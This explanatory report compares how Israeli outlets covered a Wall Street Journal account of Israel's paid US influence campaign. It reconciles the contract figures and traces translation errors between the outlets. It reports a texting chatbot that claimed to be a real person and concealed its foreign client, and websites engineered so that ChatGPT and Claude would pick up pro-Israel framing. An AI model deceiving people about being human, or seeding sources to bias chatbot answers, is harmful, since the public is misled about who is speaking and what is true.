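# How the Israeli press covered Israel's $50 million campaign to change US public opinion (July 2026)

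## The Journal report and the campaign it described

On 18 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published *Israel's $50 Million Experiment to Change U.S. Public Opinion* (Severns, Dawsey and Andrews, 2026), an account of Israel's paid effort to improve its standing with the American public. It described millions of AI-written text messages paid for by the Israeli government, along with direct payments to conservative media. The largest contract, worth more than $45 million, went to Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016. In a Pew Research poll that March, about 60% of American adults held an unfavourable view of Israel, which the reporters attributed to the wars in Gaza and Iran. They called the attempt to reverse this "somewhat quixotic".

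Israel's efforts to present its case abroad are called *hasbara* in Hebrew, literally "explaining", and "public diplomacy" in official English texts. According to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for a more restrained American foreign policy, Israel's hasbara in the United States has included hiring lobbying firms, courting influencers, buying ads, flying in journalists and pastors, and trying to influence what AI systems produce. The Journal report covered the work done through American contractors, which involved at least six firms over the past year and dozens of people, many of them marketers, who registered as agents of Israel.

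Those registrations are the main reason outsiders know the terms of the contracts. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law, allows Americans to work for a foreign government but requires them to disclose it. Agents who carry out political activities for a foreign client must register with the Justice Department and periodically report the relationship and the money they receive (Saul Ewing, 2026). "Political activity" includes anything a person intends to influence any section of the American public on US policy, or on a foreign government's interests and relations, so a text to a mother in Alabama can count, as can a meeting with a senator. Registrants file their contracts, a statement every six months, and copies of the material they distribute, which must carry a label naming the client. Clock Tower X's *This is how we keep America safe* (2026), an email from Parscale's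 firm promoting an ad about Iran, carries such a label and names the State of Israel.

### The chain of contractors

The Israeli government's campaign reached Americans' phones through several companies. The Foreign Ministry used the Israeli Government Advertising Agency, which worked with the international advertising group Havas, and Havas hired Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine, reported this sequence when the first contract became public in September 2025. The paperwork names Havas's German arm, in Frankfurt, and Clock Tower X has an address in Medina, Ohio. In a June 2026 filing, Clock Tower X (2026) described its job as supporting Havas in a nationwide campaign "to combat anti-Semitism" on Israel's behalf.

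Clock Tower X then passed much of the work to other companies. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) used a FARA filing to trace large payments to Sparkfire, an AI chatbot company that ran the text conversations, and Portman Road Strategies, which supplied polling, consulting and advertising. The Republican strategist Mike Shields runs Portman Road Strategies and also leads Convergence Media, which employed 14 of the 18 people on Parscale's Israel team. Smaller sums went to Three Tech, a software developer, and Eyesover, an AI company of Parscale's. The Intercept named Sparkfire seven weeks before the Journal did.

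Parscale became known for using the data firm Cambridge Analytica in his digital work for Trump's 2016 campaign, then managed Trump's 2020 re-election campaign. Ynetnews, the English edition of the Israeli site Ynet, retold the Journal report at length and wrote that he no longer speaks regularly with the president but has ties to the family. He flew to Israel in late 2024 to pitch his services, and told officials there that his companies were "probably the largest thing outside of Fox News" for fighting misinformation and hatred of Jews, according to the Journal report as quoted in The Jerusalem Post.

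*Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reported that Parscale's first contract required at least 100 original pieces of content a month with 5,000 variants, and 50 million paid views a month. Four-fifths of the content was to be for platforms that people in their teens and twenties use. Havas had previously given Israeli work to SKDK, a public relations firm close to the Democrats, which planned to flood social media with automated posts. SKDK denied carrying out that part and dropped the contract just as Parscale's began.

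### Emma, Sarah and John

The texts came from senders called Emma, Sarah or John, who said they were with a group called Friends for Peace. A typical text asked how peace talks with Iran would affect global security. Sparkfire's main product, which it calls the flywheel, writes a personalised message, analyses the reply, stores the result and uses it to target the next message. Parscale told the Journal that one purpose of the texts was to learn what worried people most about Israel, answer those worries, and report the responses to the Israeli government.

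Beth Surdut, a Jewish artist, received one of the texts in June. It asked for her opinion on Israel, and she replied. The sender rephrased her reply in the next text. She wrote again and the same thing happened, until the exchange seemed to her to be going in circles. She told the sender that she did not think it was a real person, and it tried to persuade her that it was. Surdut looked for a Friends for Peace website, could not find one, and grew suspicious. She told the Journal that she did not want to talk to artificial intelligence, even for a cause she believed in.

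Sparkfire answered that human team members take part throughout the process and deal directly with recipients. That may be true, but it doesn't establish who, if anyone, was typing to Surdut. Months earlier Megan Iorio, a lawyer at a US privacy organisation, had looked at similar exchanges for Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts*. In some, the replies summarised the other person's message and then added questions or comments from a prepared stock. Iorio thought the sender could be a fairly crude chatbot or a person using a tool to choose the replies, and that neither would be a genuine conversation. Surdut's description closely fits that pattern, but it is only one recipient's account.

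The Journal's reporters found no non-profit organisation or limited company called Friends for Peace. When they asked Parscale whether it was a real organisation, he asked what they meant by a real organisation. A March 2026 filing by his firm, Clock Tower X (2026), links him to the name. It includes a copy of one of the firm's websites, Factsignal, with "Friends for Peace" in the footer, a few lines from the label naming Israel.

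Surdut's exchange seems to have stalled early. Others went further and show that the questions were meant to lead recipients to Clock Tower X's own material. Responsible Statecraft reported that in January a woman in Alabama named Jessica told "John" that she got much of her news from X. He warned her that networks of accounts were posing as civilians in Gaza, and sent her a YouTube video from Allies for Peace, a channel the firm had set up. A Californian who demanded to know the sender's sources got a link to Allyvia, another of the firm's sites. The magazine collected dozens of such exchanges, some in Spanish, from four phone numbers. Before mid-December the senders had called their group Partners in Peace, and some recipients confused it with an unrelated student programme of that name.

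The linked pages carried the FARA label, but John's opening message did not name Israel as his client. A FARA lawyer told Responsible Statecraft that if Clock Tower X was behind the texts, the texts themselves should have included the disclosure. Later in one conversation, the sender acknowledged the support of Clock Tower X on behalf of Israel.

### Websites written for chatbots

Allyvia.org, which promotes the US–Israel alliance, was also aimed at AI systems. Parscale's first contract called for websites that would produce "GPT framing results", meaning that systems such as ChatGPT and Claude would pick up the material and describe Israel more favourably. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reported nine such sites, while the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reported at least 11.

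Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, designed the method. Its team built a mock AI platform and tested which pages it would draw on. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation did best, and the team wrote the sites accordingly. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that people cannot persuade an AI system directly and can only make a page more likely to turn up when a user asks a question. Parscale's team said that popular chatbots were already using the material, but the team would not release data. Axios ran one ChatGPT search with language from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them, though a single search is weak evidence.

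The FARA label does little to help someone who reads such material through a chatbot. The Intercept pointed out that this person would have to ask for the sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom of the page to learn that a contractor for Israel had written it.

### Salem Media

Critics on the American right objected most to the part of the contract involving Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster whose hosts include Hugh Hewitt, Scott Jennings and Lara Trump, the president's daughter-in-law. Parscale is Salem's chief strategy officer. His first contract with Israel promised "integration of narrative messaging into Salem Media Network properties", so he had agreed, as Israel's agent, to place messages at a company where he was also an executive. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist and now a rival broadcaster, asked how a registered foreign agent could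 be running the second-largest conservative talk network.

Salem and Parscale replied that they do not pay hosts to say anything in particular about Israel, and that the money bought online advertising worth more than $500,000. "Our hosts have built their careers by saying exactly what they think," said David Santrella, Salem's chief executive. The filings support the advertising claim, since The Intercept had already found payments of about that size to a Salem subsidiary. But they do not show whether "integration" ever meant anything besides ads. The broadcasts cannot settle that question either, because many Salem hosts supported Israel long before the contract. Besides Parscale, Salem was also linked to Israel through Ashley Evdokimo, its vice president for communications, who had registered as an agent for Israel in October 2025.

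### Churches and influencers

Show Faith by Works, a San Diego company that the Christian activist Chad Schnitger started in July 2025, had a separate contract. It planned to reach about 4 million people in the American Southwest, chiefly megachurch members and Christian students, by geofencing, which means drawing a virtual boundary around a place such as a church and sending ads to phones based on their location. In its plan, the company wrote of "positive associations with the Nation of Israel" and of linking Palestinians with "extremist factions". It named the actor Chris Pratt and the basketball player Steph Curry as ideal spokesmen. Pratt's representative told the Journal that nobody had contacted him, and Curry's did not reply.

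It is unclear how much of this happened. Schnitger told the Journal that the group had since changed its plans and put the budget mainly into a mobile museum with video displays. JTA, a Jewish news agency, had reported in October 2025 that the plan already included a travelling "October 7th Experience" for church car parks, and FOX 10 Phoenix's *How this $3.2 million Israeli campaign will digitally target Arizona Christians* found a large item for "grassroots equipment" in the proposed costs. The balance between the exhibit and the phone ads seems to have changed. In Show Faith by Works' *Supplemental Statement* (2026), which covers the six months to 31 March, Schnitger ticked pamphlets and other publications as the group's materials and left the box for advertising campaigns empty. That fits his account, although a blank box is weak evidence.

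The Journal's findings on influencers were more tentative. Israel and its agents had paid influencers' companies, but the documents do not specify that the payments were for posts. Stefanie and Caleb Rouse, who make evangelical content about marriage and prayer, own a company that received $4,500 from an Israeli contractor in 2025 for "strategic marketing promotion". They did not respond to the Journal.

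On the left, Yoav Davis runs the Instagram page @Jews_of_NY, which has 193,000 followers, and a marketing company under contract to Israel. The company is probably Davis Media NY LLC, whose October 2025 filing for Israel through Havas appears on a U.S. Department of Justice list. In June, Davis posted cheerfully from Jerusalem's Pride Parade without disclosing whether Israel had paid for the trip or the posts. He did not answer the Journal's questions.

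Parscale, who has invested in Influentable, a firm that pays influencers for posts, said he had not hired any influencers for Israel. Ynetnews' *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) reported that people familiar with the campaign had described his network differently to Time magazine.

Israel's allies argued that the country had to counter campaigns by Iran and the pro-Palestinian movement. The Israeli Foreign Ministry did not respond to the Journal's interview requests, but a ministry official had told Time, according to Ynetnews, that Parscale had presented himself as uniquely placed to reach young conservatives. Israeli reporters had their own contacts in the ministry and were well placed to ask for more.

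### The week of the report

Time published its investigation of Parscale a few days before the Journal's report. Raw Story's *Rattled White House fears ex-aide took millions for op* (2026) dates Time's article to the night of Monday 13 July and Ynetnews dates it to the Tuesday, a difference that time zones would explain. Vice President JD Vance then accused Israel's campaign of trying to wreck the talks with Iran, which Parscale denied in the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign*. Ynet ran an article on the wider spending on 17 July. The Journal report went online the following evening in New York, which was 4 a.m. on Sunday in Israel, the start of the working week.

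Ynet, the Hebrew news site of the Yedioth Ahronoth group, published *סמסים מ-AI ב-45 מיליון דולר* (2026) ("AI texts for $45 million") before noon that Sunday. The group, which the Mozes family controls, also owns the financial daily Calcalist, whose English-language technology site, CTech, ran *Israel’s new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion*, so the two reports do not come from competing companies. Globes, a rival financial daily owned by the businesswomen Alona Bar-On and Anat Agmon, ran *הניסוי הישראלי לשינוי דעת הקהל בארה"ב שמוערך ב־50 מיליון דולר* (2026) under the names of the three Journal reporters, with a title close to the Journal's own. The Jerusalem Post is an English-language daily owned by the media owner Eli Azur. Israel's Russian speakers could read the story in Russian in NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026). The texts were still in the US news in August,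 when Severns discussed them on public radio in WBUR's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | Clock Tower X registers under FARA for its first Israeli contract, which it had drafted in late August |
| November 2025 | Americans begin to receive the texts |
| 28 May 2026 | The Intercept names Sparkfire as the texting contractor |
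| 2 June 2026 | Date of Clock Tower X's new, larger contract with Havas |
| 13–14 July 2026 | Time publishes its investigation of Parscale's campaign |
| 17 July 2026 | Ynet publishes its own article on Israel's spending |
| 18 July 2026, 9 pm in New York | The Journal report appears |
| 19 July 2026, Israeli time | ynet follows at 11:40, NEWSru.co.il at 11:56 and Globes at 16:03 |

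## Telling original Israeli reporting from repetition of the Journal

By the evening of Sunday 19 July, Israeli news sites had run at least seven articles about the campaign, in Hebrew, English and Russian. Nearly all of them retold one American article, though a reader who found them in search results could think seven newsrooms had confirmed the same facts. Most of the differences between them came from translation, shortening, or a figure added from older coverage.

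### Four checks

The quickest check is the byline. Globes printed the Journal reporters' names in Hebrew letters under the headline, the page's author field lists "The Wall Street Journal", and the site's menu has a permanent section for the Journal's articles. The Globes article was therefore a licensed translation of the Journal's own reporting. Ynet signed its own Hebrew article that morning only "ynet", which usually means that desk staff compiled it from other outlets. An article with a personal byline can also be a summary of the Journal's report, as are Corinne Baum's *Israel spends millions to influence US opinion, WSJ reports* in The Jerusalem Post and Alexander Bavira's *WSJ раскрыла детали кампании Израиля* (2026) ("The WSJ revealed details of Israel's campaign") on MigNews, a Russian-language Israeli site.

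The time of publication helps most with early articles, because nothing published before the Journal report can depend on it. This rules out the Journal as a source for Ynet's article of 17 July, the main piece of original Israeli reporting. But an early article may depend on another foreign report. Ynet's unsigned *מנהל הקמפיין של טראמפ* (2026) ("Trump's campaign manager"), published at 17:11 on Tuesday 14 July, already included Parscale's fee of $1.5 million a month and the anger at him in Jerusalem, but it was a summary of Time magazine's reporting.

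The publication times of the Sunday articles also indicate what original reporting was possible. Ynet published at 11:40 a.m. Israel time, when it was 4:40 a.m. in New York, and The Jerusalem Post published at 2:33 p.m., when it was 7:33 a.m. there. An Israeli reporter could have called the Foreign Ministry in those hours, but would have had little chance of reaching a texting contractor or a Christian broadcaster in the United States.

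Attribution takes longer to check, because the reader has to see whom the writer credits for each fact. Ynetnews, which ran the longest English retelling at 13:47, credited the Journal at the top and at several points further down, but not for every quotation. It quoted Beth Surdut, the artist who argued with a Friends for Peace texter, "in an interview", Sparkfire's spokesperson "in a statement", and the founder of Show Faith by Works "in an email", without saying that all three were answering the Journal. Ynetnews was more careful about the Foreign Ministry, writing that it had not responded to the Journal's requests. The article doesn't mention any request from Ynet's own staff to the ministry, which is in Jerusalem.

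The Jerusalem Post made the opposite mistake and attributed too cautiously. Baum wrote that the Journal "alleged" that Israel had retained at least six firms, and called the report "the latest accusation" that Parscale had been hired to act for Israel. Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, had been on the public register of foreign agents since September 2025, so his employment was already on record. Bavira likewise described an "alleged" information campaign. Such wording protects a newspaper when its only source is another newspaper, but here it makes facts in a government filing sound unconfirmed.

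In the last lines of its article, NEWSru.co.il credited the Journal with the remark that nobody had yet proved the chatbot work effective. The closing sentence, which says there was no sign so far that the money had changed the trend in opinion, has no attribution. It may be the Journal's judgement or the site's own.

As far as their articles show, Ynetnews, CTech, NEWSru.co.il and MigNews did not speak to anyone new or obtain a new document. Baum added material from outside the Journal report: a July poll by Pew, Israel's earlier hasbara budgets, a think tank's memo on Qatar, and contract terms from Time. Her article is the most useful of the Sunday summaries for context, but all of this material was already public. Before July, All Israel News' *Experts skeptical Israel’s PR surge will improve its image* had reported the $730 million budget for 2026 and the previous budget of $150 million.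 The terms Baum credited to Time, such as the share of content for young audiences, had been in the American press since autumn 2025, when Truthout's *Israel Has a New $6M Plan to Flood Gen Z Platforms* took them from the FARA filing.

The Pew figures in the Post and the Journal measure different things. According to Baum in the Post, 69% of American adults had an unfavourable opinion of the Israeli government in July, and 42% had an unfavourable opinion of the Israeli people. The Journal's figure of about 60%, from March, was for Israel as a country, so the two papers' figures don't show that Israel lost nine points in four months.

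### Who copied whom

Small shared details show which version a writer used. Baum wrote that at least three dozen new people had registered as agents for Israel. Bavira put the number at about thirty, perhaps a loose translation of the same figure. Ynet's Hebrew version, Ynetnews and CTech all say only "dozens". So Baum probably worked from the Journal's English version and CTech from Ynetnews. Bavira may also have worked from the Journal's English version.

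Other passages in CTech support this. Its sample text message and its quotation from the Salem contract match Ynetnews word for word, in places where Ynetnews differs from the Journal. The two sites have the same owner, so the borrowing is unremarkable, but their agreement shouldn't count as confirmation. CTech added general remarks on AI and persuasion, a sentence beginning "critics say" with no critics named, and a mistaken reference to "former President Donald Trump", who was in office.

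Walla's *משפיעני רשת ומניפולציות ב-AI* (2026) ("Influencers and AI manipulations") followed at 12:39 and credited the Journal directly under the headline. The page's browser-tab title uses the milder "AI messages" instead of "AI manipulations".

News searches for Haaretz, The Times of Israel and Maariv by name found no article on the Journal report. Broader searches found nothing from Israel Hayom or the television and radio broadcasters. These results are only weak evidence that the outlets ignored the story, especially for the broadcasters, which often don't publish their items as web pages.

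| Outlet | Date and time in Israel | Author | Type | What it added | Errors and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ynet (Hebrew) | 14 July, 17:11 | Unsigned | Summary of Time | Time's findings in Hebrew, before the Journal report | None evident |
| Ynet (Hebrew) | 19 July, 11:40 | Unsigned | Summary of the Journal, with Time | An explanation of "quixotic" | Gives the whole contract as the price of the texts |
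| NEWSru.co.il (Russian) | 19 July, 11:56 | Unsigned | Summary of the Journal | A link to the original; the target of 50 million views a month | "Allocated" for money under contract |
| Walla (Hebrew) | 19 July, 12:39 | Not identified | Summary of the Journal | Nothing evident | "Manipulations" in the headline |
| Ynetnews (English) | 19 July, 13:47 | Unsigned | English version of Ynet's summary | The fullest retelling in English | Same price error; altered quotations |
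| The Jerusalem Post (English) | 19 July, 14:33 | Corinne Baum | Summary with additions | July poll, earlier budgets, Time's contract terms | $400 billion for Qatar; contract value given as money paid |
| Globes (Hebrew) | 19 July, 16:03 | The Journal's reporters | Licensed translation | A Hebrew headline and an illustration | "Estimated at" |
| MigNews (Russian) | 19 July, 18:59 | Alexander Bavira | Summary of the Journal | Nothing evident | Wrong date for the $45 million contract |
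| CTech (English) | No date shown | None shown | Rewrite of Ynetnews | General comment on AI persuasion | "Former President" Trump |

In MigNews, Bavira wrote that Clock Tower X won a $45 million contract in September 2025, but he seems to have confused two contracts. The firm did sign up to work for Israel that month, under a first contract that Truthout put at $6 million. The larger contract dates from June 2026, and Severns and colleagues described it as recently signed. The error makes the campaign look several times bigger in its first months than the first contract allowed. Bavira also reported Salem and Clock Tower X as saying that the money went exclusively on advertising, a firmer answer than they gave the Journal.

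### Where "experiment" came from

The word "experiment" reached Israeli readers through Globes, whose Hebrew headline follows the Journal's almost word for word and translates as "The Israeli experiment to change public opinion in the US, estimated at $50 million". The Journal's reporters wrote of an "effort" and an "influence campaign" in their opening paragraphs, and neither Ynetnews nor CTech quoted an Israeli official calling it an experiment. The word therefore reflects how the Journal's editors framed the story and is not evidence that Israeli officials planned a trial of any kind.

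Other Israeli editors chose different nouns. Ynet and Walla used the Hebrew for "influence operation", which sounds military, while The Jerusalem Post and CTech used "influence campaign". NEWSru.co.il linked to the Journal report, whose web address contains "experiment", but used *popytka* ("attempt") in its own headline.

The Globes headline differs from the Journal's only in adding the words "estimated at". The Journal gave $50 million without qualification. "Estimated" is arguably the more honest word for a rounded total, but it suggests that an expert had valued the campaign, when the largest part of the sum is the value of a contract. The line below the headline also differs slightly. In English, Israel was trying to "shore up" its reputation in the United States, which implies that the reputation was weakened but still intact. The Hebrew verb, *leshakem*, means to rehabilitate or rebuild,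 and implies that the damage has already happened.

Ynet's headline used the Journal's word "quixotic" rather than its word "experiment". Severns and her colleagues had called the effort "somewhat quixotic" in passing, but Ynet dropped "somewhat" and made "quixotic" the main description of the campaign for Hebrew readers. Ynet also added its own explanation of the word, as naive and unrealistic. Ynetnews repeated that explanation in English, where it looks as though the Journal had written it.

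### "$45 million for AI text messages"

Ynet's Hebrew headline also gave a price for the texts, which Ynetnews repeated as "$45 million for AI text messages". The Journal had described the texts as "one piece" of a contract worth more than $45 million. Further down in its article, Ynetnews reported that the texting company had received $6.5 million by mid-May, about a seventh of the sum in the headline.

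The mistake probably arose when editors shortened the story for a headline and joined the largest number to the strangest fact. Anyone who read only the headline would have thought that Israel had spent the whole $45 million on messages from Emma and Sarah. CTech, working from the same material, avoided this by referring to "the broader government-funded contract".

The Jerusalem Post made a related error in its text. Baum wrote that Israel "paid at least $50 million" to American firms and that Parscale "was paid over $45 million". The second figure is the most that Clock Tower X could earn over the full term of its contract, which was less than seven weeks old.

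### Qatar's $400 billion

The Jerusalem Post also published the oddest number in the Israeli coverage, Baum's claim that nations such as Qatar had in the past spent around $400 billion to influence American public opinion. Baum cited a June memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that is strongly critical of Qatar. The figure did not come from the Journal's expert, Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute. In Ynetnews's version of the passage, he said only that Qatar and other countries had spent large sums over the years.

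$400 billion is not believable as a sum spent on persuasion. It is nearly two years of Qatar's entire economic output, which is roughly $220 billion a year, and 8,000 times the $50 million in the Journal's headline. In the sentence before that figure, Baum reported that Israel was on track to spend more this year than any other country on influence disclosed to the US government. Both statements can be true only if they measure very different things.

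The $400 billion figure has two likely explanations. Someone may have typed "billion" for "million", since $400 million over many years would be a plausible total for lobbying and publicity. Or the memo may add up everything Qatar has put into the United States, including investments, arms purchases and gifts to universities, which a critic of Qatar might well count as buying influence. Only the memo would show which explanation is right, and the article gives neither its title nor a link. Either way, the $400 billion can't be compared with Israel's contracts as an advertising budget.

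### The Salem clause and other altered quotations

The Jerusalem Post and Ynetnews both quote the Salem clause of Parscale's first contract in English, but their wording differs. The Jerusalem Post has "integration of narrative messaging into Salem Media Network properties and aligned distribution channels", and Ynetnews has "integrating narrative messages into Salem Media assets and aligned distribution channels".

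The Post's version is almost certainly the contract's own wording, since Truthout's article, which drew on the FARA filing some nine months before the Journal report, also refers to "Salem Media Network properties". Ynetnews appears to have translated the clause back into English from Ynet's Hebrew translation, where the word *nekhasim* means both "properties" and "assets", and wrongly chosen "assets". In the media business a "property" is an outlet such as a radio station, a website or a podcast, whereas an "asset" could be anything the company owns. The mistranslation therefore makes the clause vaguer on the important question of whether the messages would go into programmes.

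Ynetnews repeated material from the Journal that had been translated into Hebrew and back into English. It labelled a sample conversation from the Journal report "translated from Hebrew", although the Journal had published it in English. Similar changes in wording appear throughout the article. The Journal's sample text included a question about how "the U.S. and Israel's peace talks with Iran" would "impact" global security, which in Ynetnews became how "U.S.-Israel peace talks" would "affect" it. Parscale's companies are "the largest thing outside of Fox News" in the Post and "the biggest thing" in Ynetnews. Ynetnews also added a "t" to the surname of Chad Schnitger, of Show Faith by Works.

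Most of these changes are harmless, but one alters the meaning. Schnitger's group wrote of creating "positive associations with the Nation of Israel", which in marketing means the pleasant thoughts a name brings to mind. Ynetnews has "positive connections" instead, which sounds as if the group meant to build ties between churches and Israelis.

Ynetnews made a more serious error with Vice President Vance. The Journal summarised his complaint, writing that he had accused Israel's campaign of trying to undermine US negotiations to end the Iran conflict. Ynetnews put nearly the same words in quotation marks and attributed them to Vance himself. Its next sentence quoted him at greater length, in English too natural to have been translated back from Hebrew, so Ynetnews probably took that part from an English source. Anyone quoting the Americans in this story should take their words from the Journal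 or the filings, and use Ynetnews for the outline.

### Two editions of the same story

Ynet's Hebrew and English editions also differ in tone. In its 14 July article on Time's investigation, Ynet wrote in the summary under the Hebrew headline that officials in Jerusalem were "furious" with Parscale, while Ynetnews used the phrase "Jerusalem frustrated" in the English version that night.

The Hebrew and English editions differed more in August, when the reporter Israel Wullman wrote about a fake American research institute that published pro-Israel material for chatbots to pick up. The Hebrew headline of Wullman (2026), *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* ("A fictitious institute and hundreds of articles"), ends by saying that the Israeli effort to influence ChatGPT had failed. The English version, Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026), appeared three and a half hours later without "failed"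 in its headline. The Hebrew summary says that even official sources admitted the results were far from impressive, while the English summary says that, according to critics, the strategy might shape chatbots' answers. The English headline also replaces "hundreds" with 124, which is consistent with the "more than 100" in the Hebrew summary.

Two pairs of articles are too few to show a policy of softening the news for foreigners, and different editors on different days could easily have produced the same pattern. Wullman's article also contains less original reporting than its byline suggests, since the Hebrew summary credits investigations in the United States and Britain for the main findings. The officials who admitted poor results may have spoken to Wullman or to those foreign investigators.

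In October, Porath (2026) wrote in *Israel's flailing chatbot army* that Israel was spending huge sums on manipulating AI platforms because it could no longer rely on traditional lobbying. The article appeared in English in +972 Magazine, a left-wing site run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists.

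## Reconciling the sums of money

Reports on Israel's campaign give figures from $6 million to more than $1 billion. Most of these figures are accurate for what they cover, but they seem to conflict because journalists report four kinds of figure together and call all of them spending.

A budget allocation is money that a government has set aside for a purpose, whether or not anyone has used it. A contract value is the most that a contract provides for over its whole term. Money paid is what the client has given the contractor so far. Money spent is what has gone toward the work, such as ads, polling or text messages. The same dollar can appear in all four figures. The Israeli parliament allocates it, a contract with Clock Tower X commits it, Havas pays it to the firm, and the firm spends it on texts. Adding figures from different stages risks counting that dollar twice.

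### From $6 million to $46.5 million

Shaw reported that under Parscale's first contract, Havas was to contribute $1.5 million a month for four months, up to 31 December 2025, a total of $6 million. Clock Tower X promised to match this from its own funds, so the campaign's budget could in principle have been twice Israel's bill. It is unclear whether the firm did so.

Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, traced the next figure, $9 million, to a filing of 26 December 2025 and described it as an increase from $6 million, as did Sludge (2026). The Washington Examiner broke the $9 million down into a $6 million lump sum and a $3 million advertising budget.

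In May, however, Responsible Statecraft's *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov't cash into US media*, which The Intercept (2026) also published, reported from a new filing that Clock Tower X had received over $15 million through Havas. That is hard to reconcile with a $9 million contract. Most likely, the December agreement was worth $9 million in addition to the first $6 million. It would then have covered January to March 2026, and Poulson and Sludge would have mistaken a second contract for a larger version of the first. Alternatively, Israel may have agreed to a further $6 million early in the year. Either way, Axios's figure was probably out of date when it reported in late April that Israel had paid the firm $9 million.

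The biggest increase came in June, when Clock Tower X filed a new agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). The payment schedule lists seven monthly sums of $4.5 million, from April to October 2026, which add up to $31.5 million. It is dated 2 June, when two of those months had already passed. The document contains no figure of $45 million or more.

That figure comes from adding the $15 million already received to the $31.5 million in the new schedule, which makes $46.5 million. *The Eighth Front*, a Quincy Institute study of Israel's influence spending, gives the same total for Parscale's firm, citing both the June filing and The Intercept's article. The Journal's "more than $45 million" is almost certainly this total rounded down, since adding $31.5 million to the reported $9 million gives only $40.5 million. So the "contract" in the Israeli headlines was a running total for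 two or three successive agreements, and included both money already paid and money still to come.

The addition is correct only if none of the $15 million was for April or May. This is probably true, because Clock Tower X registered on 18 September 2025 and its first six-month reporting period would have ended in March. However, the firm filed the statement on 18 May, according to a U.S. Department of Justice list.

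The higher figure also appears in the OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026), a 29 July entry in its database of AI incidents. The entry's AI-generated summary describes the whole $46.5 million as funding for the chatbot work, much as Ynet's headline had described the whole contract as being for the texts.

### $1.5 million or $4.5 million a month

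The rate of $1.5 million a month was right for the last four months of 2025, but by April 2026 it was $4.5 million. Time magazine's investigation revived the old figure in July. Ynet repeated it in a summary on 14 July, and Eichner (2026) used it again three days later in *Inside Israel’s costly US influence operation*, Ynet's own article on the wider spending. By then, the schedule showing the higher rate had been on public file for more than five weeks.

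On 19 July Ynet's English edition reported both the old monthly rate and the Journal's new total, without comment. At $1.5 million a month, Israel would need two and a half years to pay out $45 million.

Eichner also wrote that Israel paid the money to Parscale, which could suggest a salary, but Clock Tower X has passed most of its income to others. The June filing describes the money as a monthly fee for services, though the schedule labels every instalment "Digital Advertising". According to Responsible Statecraft, the firm passed on $13 million of the first $15 million. Sparkfire got about $6 million, Portman Road Strategies just under $5 million, Salem's subsidiary more than $500,000 and Three Tech nearly $500,000. Clock Tower X kept roughly $2 million, before any costs of its own. Parscale's AI company Eyesover also received some of the money, so he had a financial interest in more than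 the share Clock Tower X kept.

According to Ynet, the Journal compared the contract with those of other Trump advisers who have worked for Saudi Arabia, India and Qatar, where lobbyists typically earned tens of thousands of dollars a month. This compares an advertising budget with personal fees. Even on the fairer comparison, the figure for Parscale's firm is much higher, since $2 million over about six months is more than $300,000 a month.

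### Sparkfire's share

Sparkfire's $6.5 million is about 14% of the $45 million contract, but the two figures cover different periods. The contract total runs to the end of October. "Mid-May" is probably when Clock Tower X filed accounts that had closed in March.

A better comparison for Sparkfire's money is the $15 million that Clock Tower X had received in the same accounts. Sparkfire took about 43% of that money, and half of everything Clock Tower X passed on. The texts were therefore a much bigger part of the campaign's first months than 14%. If Sparkfire kept the same share until October, it would receive about $20 million, still less than half the price in Ynet's headline.

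### How the Journal reached $50 million

The Israeli retellings do not explain the Journal's $50 million figure, but two contracts add up to about that amount. Parscale's was worth $46.5 million, and the Quincy Institute gives $3.2 million for Show Faith by Works, the company behind the church campaign, for a total of $49.7 million. A JTA article, which The Times of Israel ran as *Israel just quintupled its PR budget to $730 million*, put the church campaign at $4.1 million, which would bring the total to $50.6 million.

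Most of the other American contracts are too small to make much difference. Bridges Partners had up to $900,000 to pay influencers, and the Quincy Institute found that Yoav Davis, of the Instagram page @Jews_of_NY, received $161,500. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push* reported a $900,000 contract for the film producer Daniel Rosenberg. SKDK, the public relations firm that dropped its Israeli work, collected $150,000 of its $600,000 contract.

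The Journal's figure of $50 million leaves out Targeted Communications, a firm with close ties to the Republican Party. Responsible Statecraft reported in the same article that the firm received $9.9 million from Israel. That money and the smaller contracts bring the total to about $62 million, so $50 million was not the full value of Israel's publicity contracts in the United States. The newspaper may have left the firm out because Havas hired it in March 2025, more than a year before the Journal's report, or because the payments became public too late.

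Israel had paid less than $50 million by 19 July, although The Jerusalem Post used the word "paid" for that sum. Clock Tower X had received $15 million by the spring. If Havas paid the April, May and June instalments on time, that total rose to $28.5 million, and an early payment for July would have made it $33 million. Adding the full church contract gives about $36 million. Even with Targeted Communications and all the smaller firms included, the total is about $48 million.

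The Post should have written "committed". Its sentence may have become roughly true by the end of October, when the last of Parscale's seven instalments fell due, if Havas paid them all.

### Why the budget "quadrupled" and "quintupled"

The contracts are a small part of Israel's worldwide hasbara budget. The Foreign Ministry received NIS 545 million ($149 million) for 2025, according to an announcement by Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar's office that The Times of Israel reported. For 2026 the figure was NIS 2.35 billion. The New Arab's *Israel to quadruple hasbara spend in bid to salvage international reputation* (2025) converted this to $729 million, and the Quincy Institute to $750 million. The "more than $700 million" in the Journal report is the same budget.

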